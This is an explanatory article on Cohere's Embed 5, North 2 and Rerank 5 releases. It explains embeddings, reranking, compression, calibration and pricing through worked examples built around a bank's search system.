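# Cohere's North 2, Embed 5 and Rerank 5

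## Cohere and the search system behind its products

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells artificial intelligence to businesses and governments, released Embed 5, North 2 and Rerank 5 over three weeks in autumn 2026. The launch post *Embed 5*, published on 30 September, introduced two embedding models, which turn a text or an image into a list of numbers so that software can find items with similar meanings. *North 2* followed on 5 October and covers the new version of a platform on which employees build and run agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a document search. On 21 October Cohere released Rerank 5, two models that score how relevant each search result is to a question, and opened them to all users of North. Search connects the three products, because an agent that works on company business first has to find the right pages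 in the company's files.

### The company

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. The founders are Nick Frosst, Ivan Zhang and Aidan Gomez, who is now chief executive. All three studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*.

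Cohere's main selling point is control over data. Many companies use AI by sending their text to a vendor's servers. Cohere also offers private deployment, in which the customer runs the models on its own machines or in an isolated part of a cloud service, so confidential documents stay where they are. Gomez told Konrad (2025), in *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed*, that privacy was the most "under-appreciated bottleneck" to AI adoption. Cohere has a commercial interest in that view, but banks, hospitals and ministries do often face legal limits on where their records may go.

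The same pitch applies to countries. Cohere (2026) describes itself as a provider of "sovereign AI", a loose term for systems that keep data, and sometimes the supplier, under the buyer's jurisdiction. According to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), Cohere and the French firm Mistral are the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China. On 16 September 2026, Cohere agreed terms for a merger with Aleph Alpha, a Berlin company in the same market. The combined firm would keep the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and employ more than 1,000 people. The deal still needed regulators' approval at the time, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year.

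Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running contracts, reached US$240 million in 2025, against a target of US$200 million. *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported the figure in February, citing an investor memo that CNBC had obtained. The memo put growth at more than 50% a quarter. *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of September 2026, recurring revenue was up more than 165% on a year earlier. Growth of 50% a quarter multiplies revenue by about five in a year, whereas a 165% rise multiplies it by about 2.7, so growth has probably slowed, if both figures measure the same kind of revenue. By then Cohere had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before, including the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC.

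On 29 October, eight days after the Rerank 5 launch, Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion and value the company at C$35.7 billion. Dina also cites a Bloomberg valuation of US$20.5 billion, which excludes the new money. Adding a full round of US$5 billion brings it to US$25.5 billion, or C$35.7 billion at C$1.40 to the US dollar. Cohere declined to disclose how much of the round investors had already committed, though its chief financial officer said "most of it". The companies of Schwarz Group, a large European retailer, lead the round.

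The Canadian government is investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. It will pay in stages and wants regular reports on what it gets in return. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030, add at least C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure there, and keep its headquarters in Canada.

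### Earlier releases

The autumn products replace or extend a line that goes back about two years:

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Rerank 3.5 | Reranking model |
| January 2025 | North, early access | Agent platform, for selected clients |
| April 2025 | Embed 4 | Embedding model for text and images |
| August 2025 | North, general release | Agent platform |
| December 2025 | Rerank 4 | Reranking models |
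| May 2026 | Command A+ | Language model for agents |
| August 2026 | Parse | Model that converts documents into structured text |

Cohere was already promoting Embed 4 as "the optimal search engine for AI agents", according to BetaKit's *Cohere doubles down on agentic search capabilities with new Embed 4 model*. BetaKit's *Cohere launches customizable enterprise AI workspace platform North* reports that Cohere launched North alongside a separate edition for banks, which it developed with RBC. In a 2025 funding announcement on the website of PSP Investments, a Canadian pension investor, Cohere described North as the product that combines its language and search models.

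Command A+ is a language model that customers can plausibly run in their own buildings. It has 218 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 25 billion of them at a time. Cohere's developer documentation lists the minimum hardware as two Nvidia H100 chips or one newer B200. Parse converts complicated documents, such as forms or reports full of tables, into clean text in reading order, which a search system can then use.

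### From a question to an answer

Suppose a bank employee types, "Can I carry over unused vacation if I transfer to Montréal in December?" The answer is in two paragraphs of the bank's personnel policy. That policy isn't in the public text a language model learned from, so if the model answers anyway, it will produce something that sounds like a typical bank's rule. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first searches the company's documents and the language model then answers from the results.

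Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The software splits the bank's files into passages, perhaps 200,000 of them, each 500 tokens long. Models read text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and vendors bill by the token. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software stores the embeddings in an index. It usually also builds a second index that records which words occur in which passages.

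When the question arrives, the system has to cut 200,000 passages down to perhaps 100 candidates in a fraction of a second. This step is called first-stage retrieval, and there are two common ways to do it.

The older way is keyword search. Its standard formula is BM25 ("best match 25"), which researchers at City University in London developed in the 1990s and which remains hard to beat for its price. BM25 gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question and adds them up:

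points for one word = rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its rarity by 1, three occurrences by about 1.6 and ten by not quite 2, so an author gains little by repeating a word many times. Longer passages score somewhat lower for the same count, since they contain more words of every kind. Rarity has a large effect on the ranking. In the usual version of the formula, a word that occurs in 20 of the 200,000 passages has a rarity of about 9.2 and a word that occurs in half of them has 0.7, so "Montréal" counts for far more than "if".

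BM25 is excellent at finding a form number or a surname. It fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. If the employee types "vacation" but the bank's policy uses only "annual leave", BM25 gives the passage no points for the most important word in the question.

Embeddings deal with that problem. The same embedding model converts the question into numbers, and the system looks for the passages whose numbers point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists together position by position, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The calculation can be done by hand when each embedding has only two numbers. For example, the question could be (3, 4), the annual leave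 policy (4, 3) and the travel expenses policy (4, −3), each of which has length 5.

- Question and leave policy: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Question and expenses policy: (3 × 4 + 4 × −3) / (5 × 5) = 0/25 = 0

The leave policy scores much higher, even though it doesn't contain the word "vacation". Doubling its embedding to (8, 6) would leave the score at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The Embed 5 models produce 2,048 by default, and Cohere lists cosine similarity as one of three measures that work with them. Many companies run keyword and embedding search side by side and merge the candidates, since each method finds documents the other misses.

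With luck, the 100 candidates now include the right passage, but they also include many that only resemble it. One might explain what happens to unused leave when an employee resigns, and another might cover transfers out of Montréal. Their embeddings lie close to that of the right passage, which is more a limitation of the method than a fault in any particular model. The embedding model processed each passage weeks before the question was asked, and had to compress it into a single list of numbers that would serve for any question. Small distinctions, such as who is moving where, tend to get lost in that compression.

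A reranker avoids this by taking in the question and one candidate passage together. Every word of the question can affect how the model processes every word of the passage, so the model can compare "transfer to Montréal" directly with the condition in the policy. It then outputs one relevance score for the pair. The system repeats this for all 100 candidates and sorts them by score.

Reranking the whole collection would be more accurate still, but nobody does it because it would take too much computation. Scoring 100 passages of 500 tokens means processing 50,000 tokens, while scoring all 200,000 passages would mean processing 100 million for one question about vacation. The next question would require another 100 million, because each score applies to a particular question and passage, so nothing useful can be stored in advance. The embedding model also has to process those 100 million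 tokens, but only once. After that, each question requires one short embedding and many multiplications, which computers do very quickly.

Because a reranker works on raw text when a question is asked, a company can switch to a new one by changing the model's name in its code, as Cohere advises for Rerank 5. Switching to a new embedding model ordinarily means embedding the whole collection again. No reranker can recover a passage that first-stage retrieval missed, so the rest of the system then works from the wrong material.

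Finally, the software gives the language model the question and the best few passages, perhaps five. The model writes an answer, ideally citing the policy so that the employee can check it.

### Why agents make bad search expensive

Sloppy search does little harm when someone asks a single question. If it returns five passages of 500 tokens each and three are useless, the bank has paid for 1,500 unneeded tokens out of 2,500. People are also fairly good at noticing a poor result and rewording the search.

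An agent multiplies the waste. An agent asked to compare the leave rules for every country where the bank has staff, and to draft a summary, may run 20 searches. If each returns 2,500 tokens, the agent collects 50,000 tokens of search results. The language model can end up processing far more than that, because it keeps no memory between steps. The agent harness, the software that runs the model's steps and tools, typically sends the accumulated text back in each time. The model processes 2,500 tokens of results after the first search, 5,000 after the second and 50,000 after the twentieth, for a total of 525,000. With three useless passages in every five, 315,000 of those tokens are wasted. Vendors often discount text that a model has recently processed, and a good harness will drop or summarise old results, so the actual cost should be lower than these totals suggest. But if the harness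 keeps everything, the waste still grows faster than the number of searches.

Search results can also fill a model's context window, which is the most tokens it can take in at once. Command A+ accepts up to 128,000 input tokens. If each search returned five whole documents of 5,000 tokens each instead of short passages, five searches would use 125,000. Irrelevant text can also cause errors. An agent that has retrieved the rule for resigning employees may well include it in the summary, and no one is checking each step to catch the mistake.

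Cohere aimed parts of all three releases at this problem. The two Embed 5 models share one index, so a company can prepare its documents with the better model and let agents search with the faster one. Rerank 5 has an option, Context Focus, that returns passages instead of whole documents. North 2 lets administrators cap what agents spend, which limits the cost of a bad search but doesn't improve search quality.

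## Embed 5: two embedding models that share one index

Embed 5 Pro has about 2.4 billion parameters and Embed 5 Fast has about 1 billion. Both are much smaller than Command A+, which has 218 billion. The two Embed models do the same job at different speeds. Each accepts up to 128,000 tokens of text, images or both at a time and returns one embedding. Cohere lists more than 100 supported languages, including Wolof and Tibetan, but search may not work as well in Wolof as in English.

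| | Embed 5 Pro | Embed 5 Fast | Embed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 2.4 billion | About 1 billion | Not listed |
| Input | Text, images, mixed | Text, images, mixed | Text, images, mixed |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Numbers per embedding | 256, 512, 768, 1,024, 1,536 or 2,048 | Same as Pro | 256, 512, 1,024 or 1,536 |
| Default | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,536 |

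Judging by its specifications, Embed 5 is a modest step from Embed 4. Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* already advertised the long context window and the mixed input. Mixed input is useful for a page whose meaning is partly visual, such as a chart with a one-line caption, where a text-only model would embed the caption and miss the chart. AWS's *Cohere’s Embed v4 multimodal embeddings model now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes how Embed 4 processes tables, diagrams and handwritten notes directly, where older models often needed a lot of software to prepare them first. Embed 5 adds a second, cheaper model, two more output sizes and, according to Cohere's own tests, better search results.

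The context window matters less in an embedding model than in a language model. A 500-token passage and a 128,000-token personnel manual each become 2,048 numbers. One sentence about unused vacation would barely affect the manual's embedding, so a search for that rule could easily miss it. To find particular facts, companies should still split their documents into short passages. Embedding a whole document makes more sense for sorting files by topic or spotting near-duplicates.

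### Why two models normally need two indexes

Embeddings from two separately trained models usually can't be compared, even if both models are good. The vacation example from the previous section shows why. Suppose a second model has learned exactly the same relationships as the first, but with everything turned a quarter-turn clockwise:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
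| Leave policy | (4, 3) | (3, −4) |
| Expenses policy | (4, −3) | (−3, −4) |

Within the second model, nothing has gone wrong. The question still has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the leave policy and 0 with the expenses policy. But if the bank indexes its documents with the first model and embeds the question with the second, it gets these scores:

- Question and leave policy: (4 × 4 + −3 × 3) / 25 = 7/25 = 0.28
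- Question and expenses policy: (4 × 4 + −3 × −3) / 25 = 25/25 = 1

The expenses policy is now a perfect match for a question about vacation. The software wouldn't report an error, because both models produce lists of the same length and the calculation still runs.

Training causes this mismatch. A model typically starts with at least some random parameters and is trained to place related texts closer together than unrelated ones. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so training doesn't determine which direction ends up meaning "leave". Two real models will also produce somewhat different similarities for the same texts, so rotating one model's embeddings wouldn't fully fix the mismatch.

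### How developers align two models

One way to give two models a shared embedding space is to train the large model first, then train the small one to reproduce its embeddings. Both models embed the same text, and the training software adjusts the small model's parameters to reduce the distance between the two results. After enough examples, the small model places a new text close to where the large one would. The match won't be exact, since the small model has less capacity to pick up fine distinctions.

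Developers can also train on searches directly. The small model embeds a question, while the large model embeds the right passage and several wrong ones. A common formula for the error is:

error = −ln( e^(s/t) / sum of e^(sᵢ/t) over all the passages )

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the right passage, and sᵢ is the question's similarity to each passage, including the right one. The setting t controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. Suppose t is 0.1, the right passage scores 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.88 and the error 0.13. If the right passage scored 0.6 and the first wrong one 0.8, the fraction would fall to 0.12 and the error would rise to 2.13. Training repeatedly reduces the error, which brings the small model's question embeddings closer in direction to the large model's embeddings of the right passages.

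Cohere's model documentation doesn't state whether the company used either method. It also doesn't give the loss in search quality from querying a Pro index with Fast, which is an odd omission because Cohere recommends that arrangement. The quality most likely falls between that of using Fast for everything and using Pro for everything. But if the two models' embeddings are poorly aligned, the combination could do worse than Fast alone.

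Customers can check the first half of this with little effort. A company could index its documents with Pro, collect a few hundred questions whose answers it knows, and run each question through both models. Because the index is the same, any difference in results comes from the query model. Testing Fast on its own requires a second index, though a sample of the documents should be enough.

### Why Cohere recommends Pro for documents and Fast for questions

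If Pro takes a few extra hours to index the bank's files, few people will notice, and every later search benefits from the better embeddings. But an employee or an agent has to wait while a question is embedded. An agent that runs 20 searches one after another waits 20 times, so a small delay adds up.

Embedding questions with Fast instead of Pro saves very little money. A million questions of 20 tokens each contain 20 million tokens, which cost $1.60 to embed with Fast and $2.40 with Pro at the listed prices. For customers who pay by the token, the main reason to choose Fast is therefore its speed. A company that runs the models on its own hardware has another reason, since a smaller model lets the same machine handle more questions.

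A shared space also lets a company switch between models without building another index. It can use Fast for ordinary searches and Pro for difficult ones, such as a lawyer's search through old contracts.

Voyage AI, a competitor owned by the database company MongoDB, sold this idea before Cohere did. Its four Voyage 4 models produce directly comparable embeddings. MongoDB says that previous generations of embedding models required the same model for documents and questions. Like Cohere now, it suggests embedding documents with a large model and questions with a light one. The smallest Voyage 4 model has about 340 million parameters, roughly a third as many as Embed 5 Fast. Voyage AI has released it under a permissive open-source licence, so developers can embed questions on their own machines and search an index built with the largest model.

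### Making the index smaller

At Embed 5's default settings, the embeddings for 10 million passages take up 81.92 GB of memory. Each embedding contains 2,048 numbers, and each 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so one embedding needs 8,192 bytes. Cohere lets users reduce the total by keeping fewer numbers per embedding or storing each number less precisely.

| Numbers per embedding | Format | Bytes per embedding | 10 million embeddings |
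|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32-bit | 8,192 | 81.92 GB |
| 2,048 | int8 | 2,048 | 20.48 GB |
| 256 | 32-bit | 1,024 | 10.24 GB |
| 2,048 | binary | 256 | 2.56 GB |
| 256 | int8 | 256 | 2.56 GB |
| 256 | binary | 32 | 0.32 GB |

These figures cover only the embeddings. A search system also stores the passages, the data structures that speed up search and often a backup copy. The bank in the example has 200,000 passages, whose embeddings take about 1.6 GB at full size, so it has little reason to compress them.

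Keeping fewer numbers works because Embed 5 produces Matryoshka embeddings, named after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. The first 256 numbers form a usable embedding on their own, as do the first 512, and so on up to 2,048. In an ordinary model's embedding, useful information can be anywhere in the list, so cutting off seven eighths of the list could discard much of it. Standard Matryoshka training calculates the error separately for the first 256 numbers, the first 512 and each larger size, then adds the errors. The total can be low only if the model puts the most useful distinctions near the beginning.

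Developers choose the embedding size when they call the model. In one code example, Cohere uses Pro to turn three phrases, two about soup and one about London, into embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, and then calculates how similar they are. A company that has already stored the full embeddings can shorten them itself without paying to process the text again, but it has to shorten the question's embedding to the same size. If its database compares embeddings by dot product instead of cosine similarity, it should also rescale the shortened embeddings to a vector length of 1, because removing numbers reduces each one's vector length by a different amount.

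The int8 format stores each number as a whole number from −128 to 127, which takes one byte. Suppose an embedding's values lie between −1 and 1 and the software multiplies them by 127. A value of 0.337 becomes 42.8, which rounds to 43. Converting back gives 0.339, so the error is about 0.002. Over 2,048 numbers, small errors in both directions mostly cancel out.

Binary output is much cruder. It keeps only each number's sign, in a single bit, so 0.01 and 0.9 become identical. For example, (0.4, −0.1, 0.7, −0.3) becomes 1010, and (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, −0.4) becomes 1110. Software compares the two by counting the positions where they differ, here one out of four, which computers can do extremely fast. With 2,048 positions, the count still separates similar texts from unrelated ones reasonably well, but it is less reliable when two passages are almost equally relevant.

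A common compromise is to search twice. The system keeps the 2.56 GB of binary embeddings in fast memory and uses them to pick perhaps 1,000 passages. It then loads only those passages' int8 embeddings from disk and uses them to sort the passages again. The company still has to store 20.48 GB of int8 data, but disk space costs far less than memory.

### How much quality compression costs

Cohere's model documentation doesn't include measurements of how much Embed 5's search quality drops with smaller or less precise embeddings. Tests of other models give some idea of what to expect.

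BigData Boutique, a consultancy, tested Embed 4 in a real search system and cut its embeddings to a third of their size with no loss in search quality. Shortening them from Embed 4's default of 1,536 numbers to 512 would give that reduction. The result is encouraging for Embed 5, which uses the same Matryoshka approach, but the system also used keyword search, which can find documents that shortened embeddings miss. A company that uses embeddings alone might therefore lose some search quality.

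The search company Mixedbread tested binary storage on its own system. Its paper *Asymmetric Quantization* reports that storing documents as binary while keeping the questions precise made the stored data 32 times smaller. The score on nDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its first ten results, fell only from 90.26 to 89.65 out of 100. But Mixedbread's method gives each document many embeddings, sometimes thousands, so errors in some of them can cancel out. Embed 5 produces only one embedding per passage, so binary output will probably lower its score by more than 0.6 points.

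If a company also uses a reranker, the exact order of the first results matters less, as long as the right passage is among the 100 candidates. If compression moves that passage from 3rd place to 30th, the employee may never notice, but if it falls to 130th, the reranker won't receive it. A sensible test would compare how often the right passage is in the first 100 with full and with compressed embeddings.

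### Prices and availability

Cohere prices Fast at $0.08 per million tokens in its launch post. The other prices below come from CloudPrice, a website that tracks AI model prices.

| Price per million tokens | Embed 5 Pro | Embed 5 Fast | Embed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $0.12 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| Images | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.47 |

The text price for Pro is plausible, since it matches Embed 4's, but buyers should confirm it and the image prices with Cohere because CloudPrice makes some mistakes. It lists an output size of 3,072 numbers for Embed 4, twice the maximum in Cohere's documentation, and marks some Embed 5 entries as "Deprecating" although Cohere presents Embed 5 as its latest family.

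Cohere charges for embedding by the number of tokens processed, so choosing embeddings of 256 numbers instead of 2,048 reduces the storage bill but not the embedding bill. Trial access is free, with limits on use.

Embedding images could be expensive for a company with many scanned documents. If a page took 1,000 tokens as an image, embedding a million pages with Pro would cost $500 at the listed price. The same pages as text, at 500 tokens each, would cost $60. However, a tool such as Parse would first have to extract the text, which adds its own cost, and the charts may be lost. A reasonable approach would be to embed ordinary pages as text and use images only for pages that need them.

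Voyage AI charges $0.12 per million tokens for its largest Voyage 4 model, the same as the listed price of Pro, and $0.02 for the light version, a quarter of the price of Fast. The first 200 million tokens are free. Embedding questions costs little, so the difference matters mainly to companies that would also use the cheaper model for their documents.

Customers can use both Embed 5 models through Cohere's own service, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon SageMaker and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many vendors. Companies that want dedicated machines can rent them through Cohere's Model Vault. According to Cohere's *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*, the standard version runs in the United States, the European Union and Canada, and customers pay for each graphics processor by the hour. Hourly pricing suits a steady, heavy workload better than occasional searches.

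For private deployment, Cohere also supplies versions of the models with less precise parameters. Unlike compressing the embeddings, this shrinks the model but not the index. At 2 bytes per parameter, Pro needs about 4.8 GB of memory for its parameters and Fast about 2 GB. Storing each parameter in 1 byte would halve both figures.

Cohere's platform table lists neither model under Amazon Bedrock or Oracle's cloud. The table may be out of date, since it still marks Embed 4 as "Coming Soon" on Bedrock, where AWS has offered it since 2 October 2025. Embed 4 reached Bedrock more than five months after its April launch, so Bedrock customers may have to wait a while for Embed 5 too.

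### Moving from Embed 4

A company that moves from Embed 4 to Embed 5 should plan to re-embed its whole collection. Cohere promises that Pro and Fast share an embedding space, but makes no such promise about Embed 4 and Embed 5 in its documentation. Both generations can produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a developer who changed the model only for new questions might get bad results without an error message. Voyage AI's customers also have to re-embed their data when they move from Voyage 3 to Voyage 4, according to Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to the models.

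At the listed prices, re-embedding a billion tokens costs $120 with Pro or $80 with Fast. The bank's 100 million tokens would cost $12 or $8. Many companies overlap neighbouring passages so that a rule isn't cut in half. If each 500-token passage repeats 50 tokens from the one before, a billion tokens of documents become about 1.11 billion tokens of input, and the price with Pro rises to $133.

At costs this low, few companies have a reason to index with Fast to save money. Indexing time may matter more, especially on private hardware. Indexing a billion tokens would take just under three hours at 100,000 tokens per second, but more than two days at 5,000.

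The safest way to switch is to build the new index beside the old one. The company re-embeds its original passages with Pro and adds new documents to both indexes in the meantime. For 10 million passages at the default sizes, the old index takes 61.44 GB and the new one 81.92 GB, so the company temporarily needs about 143 GB. It can then run the same questions through both indexes and switch its users to the new one once it is satisfied with the results.

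Settings that depend on similarity scores also need to be checked. If the old system discarded every passage with a similarity below 0.5, the company may need a different limit, because Embed 5 may give relevant passages generally higher or lower scores than Embed 4 did, even when it ranks them better.

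## Rerank 5: how documents are scored and when to discard them

Rerank 5 gives each document from first-stage retrieval a relevance score between 0 and 1. Engineers call a reranker a cross-encoder because it processes the question and a document together, as MongoDB's *What are Rerankers?* explains.

An example in Cohere's release notes shows why that helps. The question is "What is the capital of the United States?" and all five candidate passages contain the word "capital". The passage about capital punishment contains "capital" and "United States" twice each, while the correct passage, about Washington, contains each once. A keyword search could easily put the wrong passage first, but a reranker can use the whole question to distinguish capital cities from capital punishment.

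### Pro and Fast

| | Rerank 5 Pro | Rerank 5 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 2 billion | About 500 million |
| Context window, question and document together | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Input | Text only | Text only |
| Documents per request | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Suggested threshold | About 0.5 | About 0.45 |
| Reported price per million tokens | $0.05 | $0.02 |

Cohere recommends Pro for complicated questions and for long or specialised documents, and Fast for heavy traffic and for agents that run many searches. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, Fast has up to 2.9 times the throughput of Pro, according to launch figures from Cohere that the Chinese technology site DoNews reported. A company that runs the models on its own hardware could therefore need roughly a third as many chips for the same traffic, though a single search won't necessarily be 2.9 times faster.

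Both models accept only text, while Embed 5 also accepts images. If a bank embeds its scanned pages as images, employees can find those pages, but Rerank 5 can't score them until a tool such as Parse has extracted the text. Rerank 5 also doesn't support instructions that change how it judges relevance, so a company that wants it to prefer the newest version of a policy, for example, would have to filter out the old versions itself. The models support more than 100 languages, but Cohere focused on eleven, including English, French, Chinese and Arabic.

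Rerankers work on raw text, so upgrading from Rerank 4 doesn't require a new index, but any software that uses the scores for more than sorting should be checked. Pinecone, which runs search databases for other companies, automatically moved its customers from Rerank 3.5 to Rerank 4 Fast in August 2026. It warned them to re-tune any fixed score thresholds because the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. Re-tuning also makes sense for Rerank 5, whose scores Cohere has calibrated.

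### How Rerank 5 handles long documents

A context window of 32,768 tokens holds about 48 to 50 pages, according to Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank*. By default, however, Rerank 5 processes only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, or about six pages.

Suppose the bank sends Rerank 5 a 20,000-token report, about 30 pages, with the answer on the last page. Rerank 5 cuts off the last 24 pages and scores the rest. If the opening pages are about something else, the report gets a low score and the system may discard the only document that contains the answer. If the opening pages happen to match the question, the report gets a high score that isn't based on the answer. The score doesn't show which of these happened.

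The developer can fix this by raising the max_tokens_per_doc setting to 20,000. The report and a 20-token question then take up 20,020 tokens, which fits in the context window. But the model has to process almost five times as much text. At the reported price, scoring 100 such reports with Pro would cost $0.10 instead of about $0.02, assuming Cohere charges only for the text that remains after the cut.

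Another solution is to split the report into 40 passages of 500 tokens before the search. The last page then gets its own score, and the search system can pass that page on without the other 29. Cohere recommends that customers split documents themselves if they want more control. The bank in the earlier example already does this, so the 4,096-token limit wouldn't affect it. Companies that send whole documents or long database records should check the setting first. The order of the fields in a record also matters. If a support ticket begins with a 5,000-token error log, Rerank 5 won't process the customer's description of the problem that follows.

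Cohere describes a different procedure for Rerank 4. If a document is too long for the context window, the model splits it into chunks, scores each one against the question and keeps the highest score. The 20,000-token report would fit in a single chunk, so the score would take its last page into account. A 100,000-token manual with a 100-token question would need four chunks. If they scored 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.91, the manual would get 0.91. Using the highest score is sensible because one good section is enough to answer a question, while the average, 0.29, could push the manual far down the list.

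Taking the highest chunk score favours long documents, though, because each chunk is another chance for the model to make a mistake. If it wrongly gave a high score to 5% of irrelevant chunks, and those errors were independent, an irrelevant document with four chunks would have a 19% chance of getting a high score.

It's unclear how many customers benefited from this procedure. The number of chunks per document is 1 by default, which suggests that Rerank 4 scored only the first chunk unless the developer changed the setting. Cohere's *Announcing Rerank-v3.5* describes a new version of the API that replaced this setting with the 4,096-token limit, well before Rerank 5. Customers who used the newer API with Rerank 4 may therefore have already had their documents cut off at that limit.

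The current documentation isn't much clearer. The best-practice page mentions the 4,096-token default but also says Rerank 5 will be "looking at entire documents", which is true of longer documents only if the customer raises the limit. Cohere's model page says that documents longer than the full context window are split automatically, but it doesn't explain how Rerank 5 combines the scores of the parts. A developer can settle most of this by adding a sentence that answers the question to the end of a long, unrelated document and checking whether the score changes.

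### What a calibrated score means

To sort documents, a reranker only has to get the order right. One model might score three passages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another might score them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both put the passages in the same order, but a company that discards everything below 0.5 would keep two passages with the first model and none with the second.

A calibrated score has a meaning of its own, because it matches the observed chance that a document is relevant. If Rerank 5 gives 100 documents a score of about 0.8, about 80 of them should be relevant. The usual way to measure how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the documents into groups with similar scores, then compare each group's average score with the share of its documents that people judged relevant:

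ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |share relevant − average score|

Here n is the number of documents in the group and N is the number in the whole test. *DecisionRank* (2026), a paper on training rerankers, applies the same formula to pairs of documents, to check how often a model correctly picks the better one. For relevance scores, a small test with 400 documents might look like this:

| Average score | Documents | Relevant | Share relevant | Gap | Gap × n / N |
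|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.06, so the scores are off by six percentage points on average. Half of the error comes from the lowest group because it contains most of the documents, which is typical of search, where most candidates are irrelevant. For a company that sets its threshold at 0.5, the middle group matters more because its gap is the largest.

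A low ECE doesn't guarantee good search results. In this test, 110 of the 400 documents are relevant, so a model that scored every document 0.275 would have an ECE of zero but couldn't rank them. *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem in a comparison of models trained to give calibrated answers to questions with models trained specifically for reranking. At sizes up to 9 billion parameters, the specialised rerankers kept better passages at a fixed threshold, because the calibrated models ranked passages less well and their calibration couldn't make up for it.

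Calibration is also difficult. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) explain one reason in the Cohere paper *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. If a model only compares documents for the same question, its scores show which document is better but not whether any of them is good. The best document in a poor set can therefore score as high as the best in a good one.

To solve this, they had a language model compare each question's documents with one another and check each document against the same five criteria, such as whether it directly answers the question. They then used those criteria to put the scores for all questions on one scale. The ECE fell from 0.371 to 0.017 when measured against the language model's own answers. The calibrated scores had an ECE of 0.054 when measured against the grades of 46 human annotators.

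Schmidt and colleagues designed the method to produce better labels for testing rerankers, and the Cohere rerankers in their experiments were from the Rerank 4 family. The paper shows that Cohere's researchers understand the problem well, but customers can't judge from it how well Rerank 5 solves the problem.

### The evidence for Rerank 5's calibration

Cohere reports that Rerank 5 has a far lower ECE than competing models on TREC-DL and other public test sets. TREC-DL is a collection of search questions and web passages, which assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded by hand. The DoNews article gives no ECE figures, so it doesn't show whether Rerank 5 is well calibrated or only better calibrated than its competitors.

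Independent results for other models are a reason to be careful. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of seven models, all from developers other than Cohere, with the NIST grades. None was well calibrated without a correction. The seven included Jev, whose developer, TypeSafe, promises calibrated probabilities. On the 2021 edition of TREC-DL, only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.211.

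The correction they tried is simple. It converts each score p into a new score p′ with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The number a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and b moves them all up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.67. The order of the documents stays the same as long as a is positive. Zhuang and colleagues chose the two numbers using 2,257 graded pairs from 2019. The correction cut Jev's ECE from 0.211 to 0.100 on the 2021 data.

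The correction didn't carry over reliably to other subjects. On four collections that included news and medical research, it raised Jev's average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206. Scores that match the grades for web passages may therefore be too high or too low for a bank's personnel policies. Rerank 5 may well do better, but good results on TREC-DL alone wouldn't show that.

ZeroEntropy's *Introducing zerank-2* made much the same promise before Rerank 5 came out. It claimed that a score of 0.8 from its reranker means about 80% relevance, and cited Cohere's as an example of scores too scattered for a single threshold. Buyers who care about calibration should test both vendors' models on the same documents.

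### How a threshold lets a system find nothing

First-stage retrieval returns passages even when none are relevant. If a bank employee asks whether the bank pays for gym memberships, and no document mentions them, the search still returns the 100 closest passages. A reranker without a threshold sorts these and passes the top five to the language model. They might be about travel expenses and health insurance, but they look official, and the model may well construct an answer from them.

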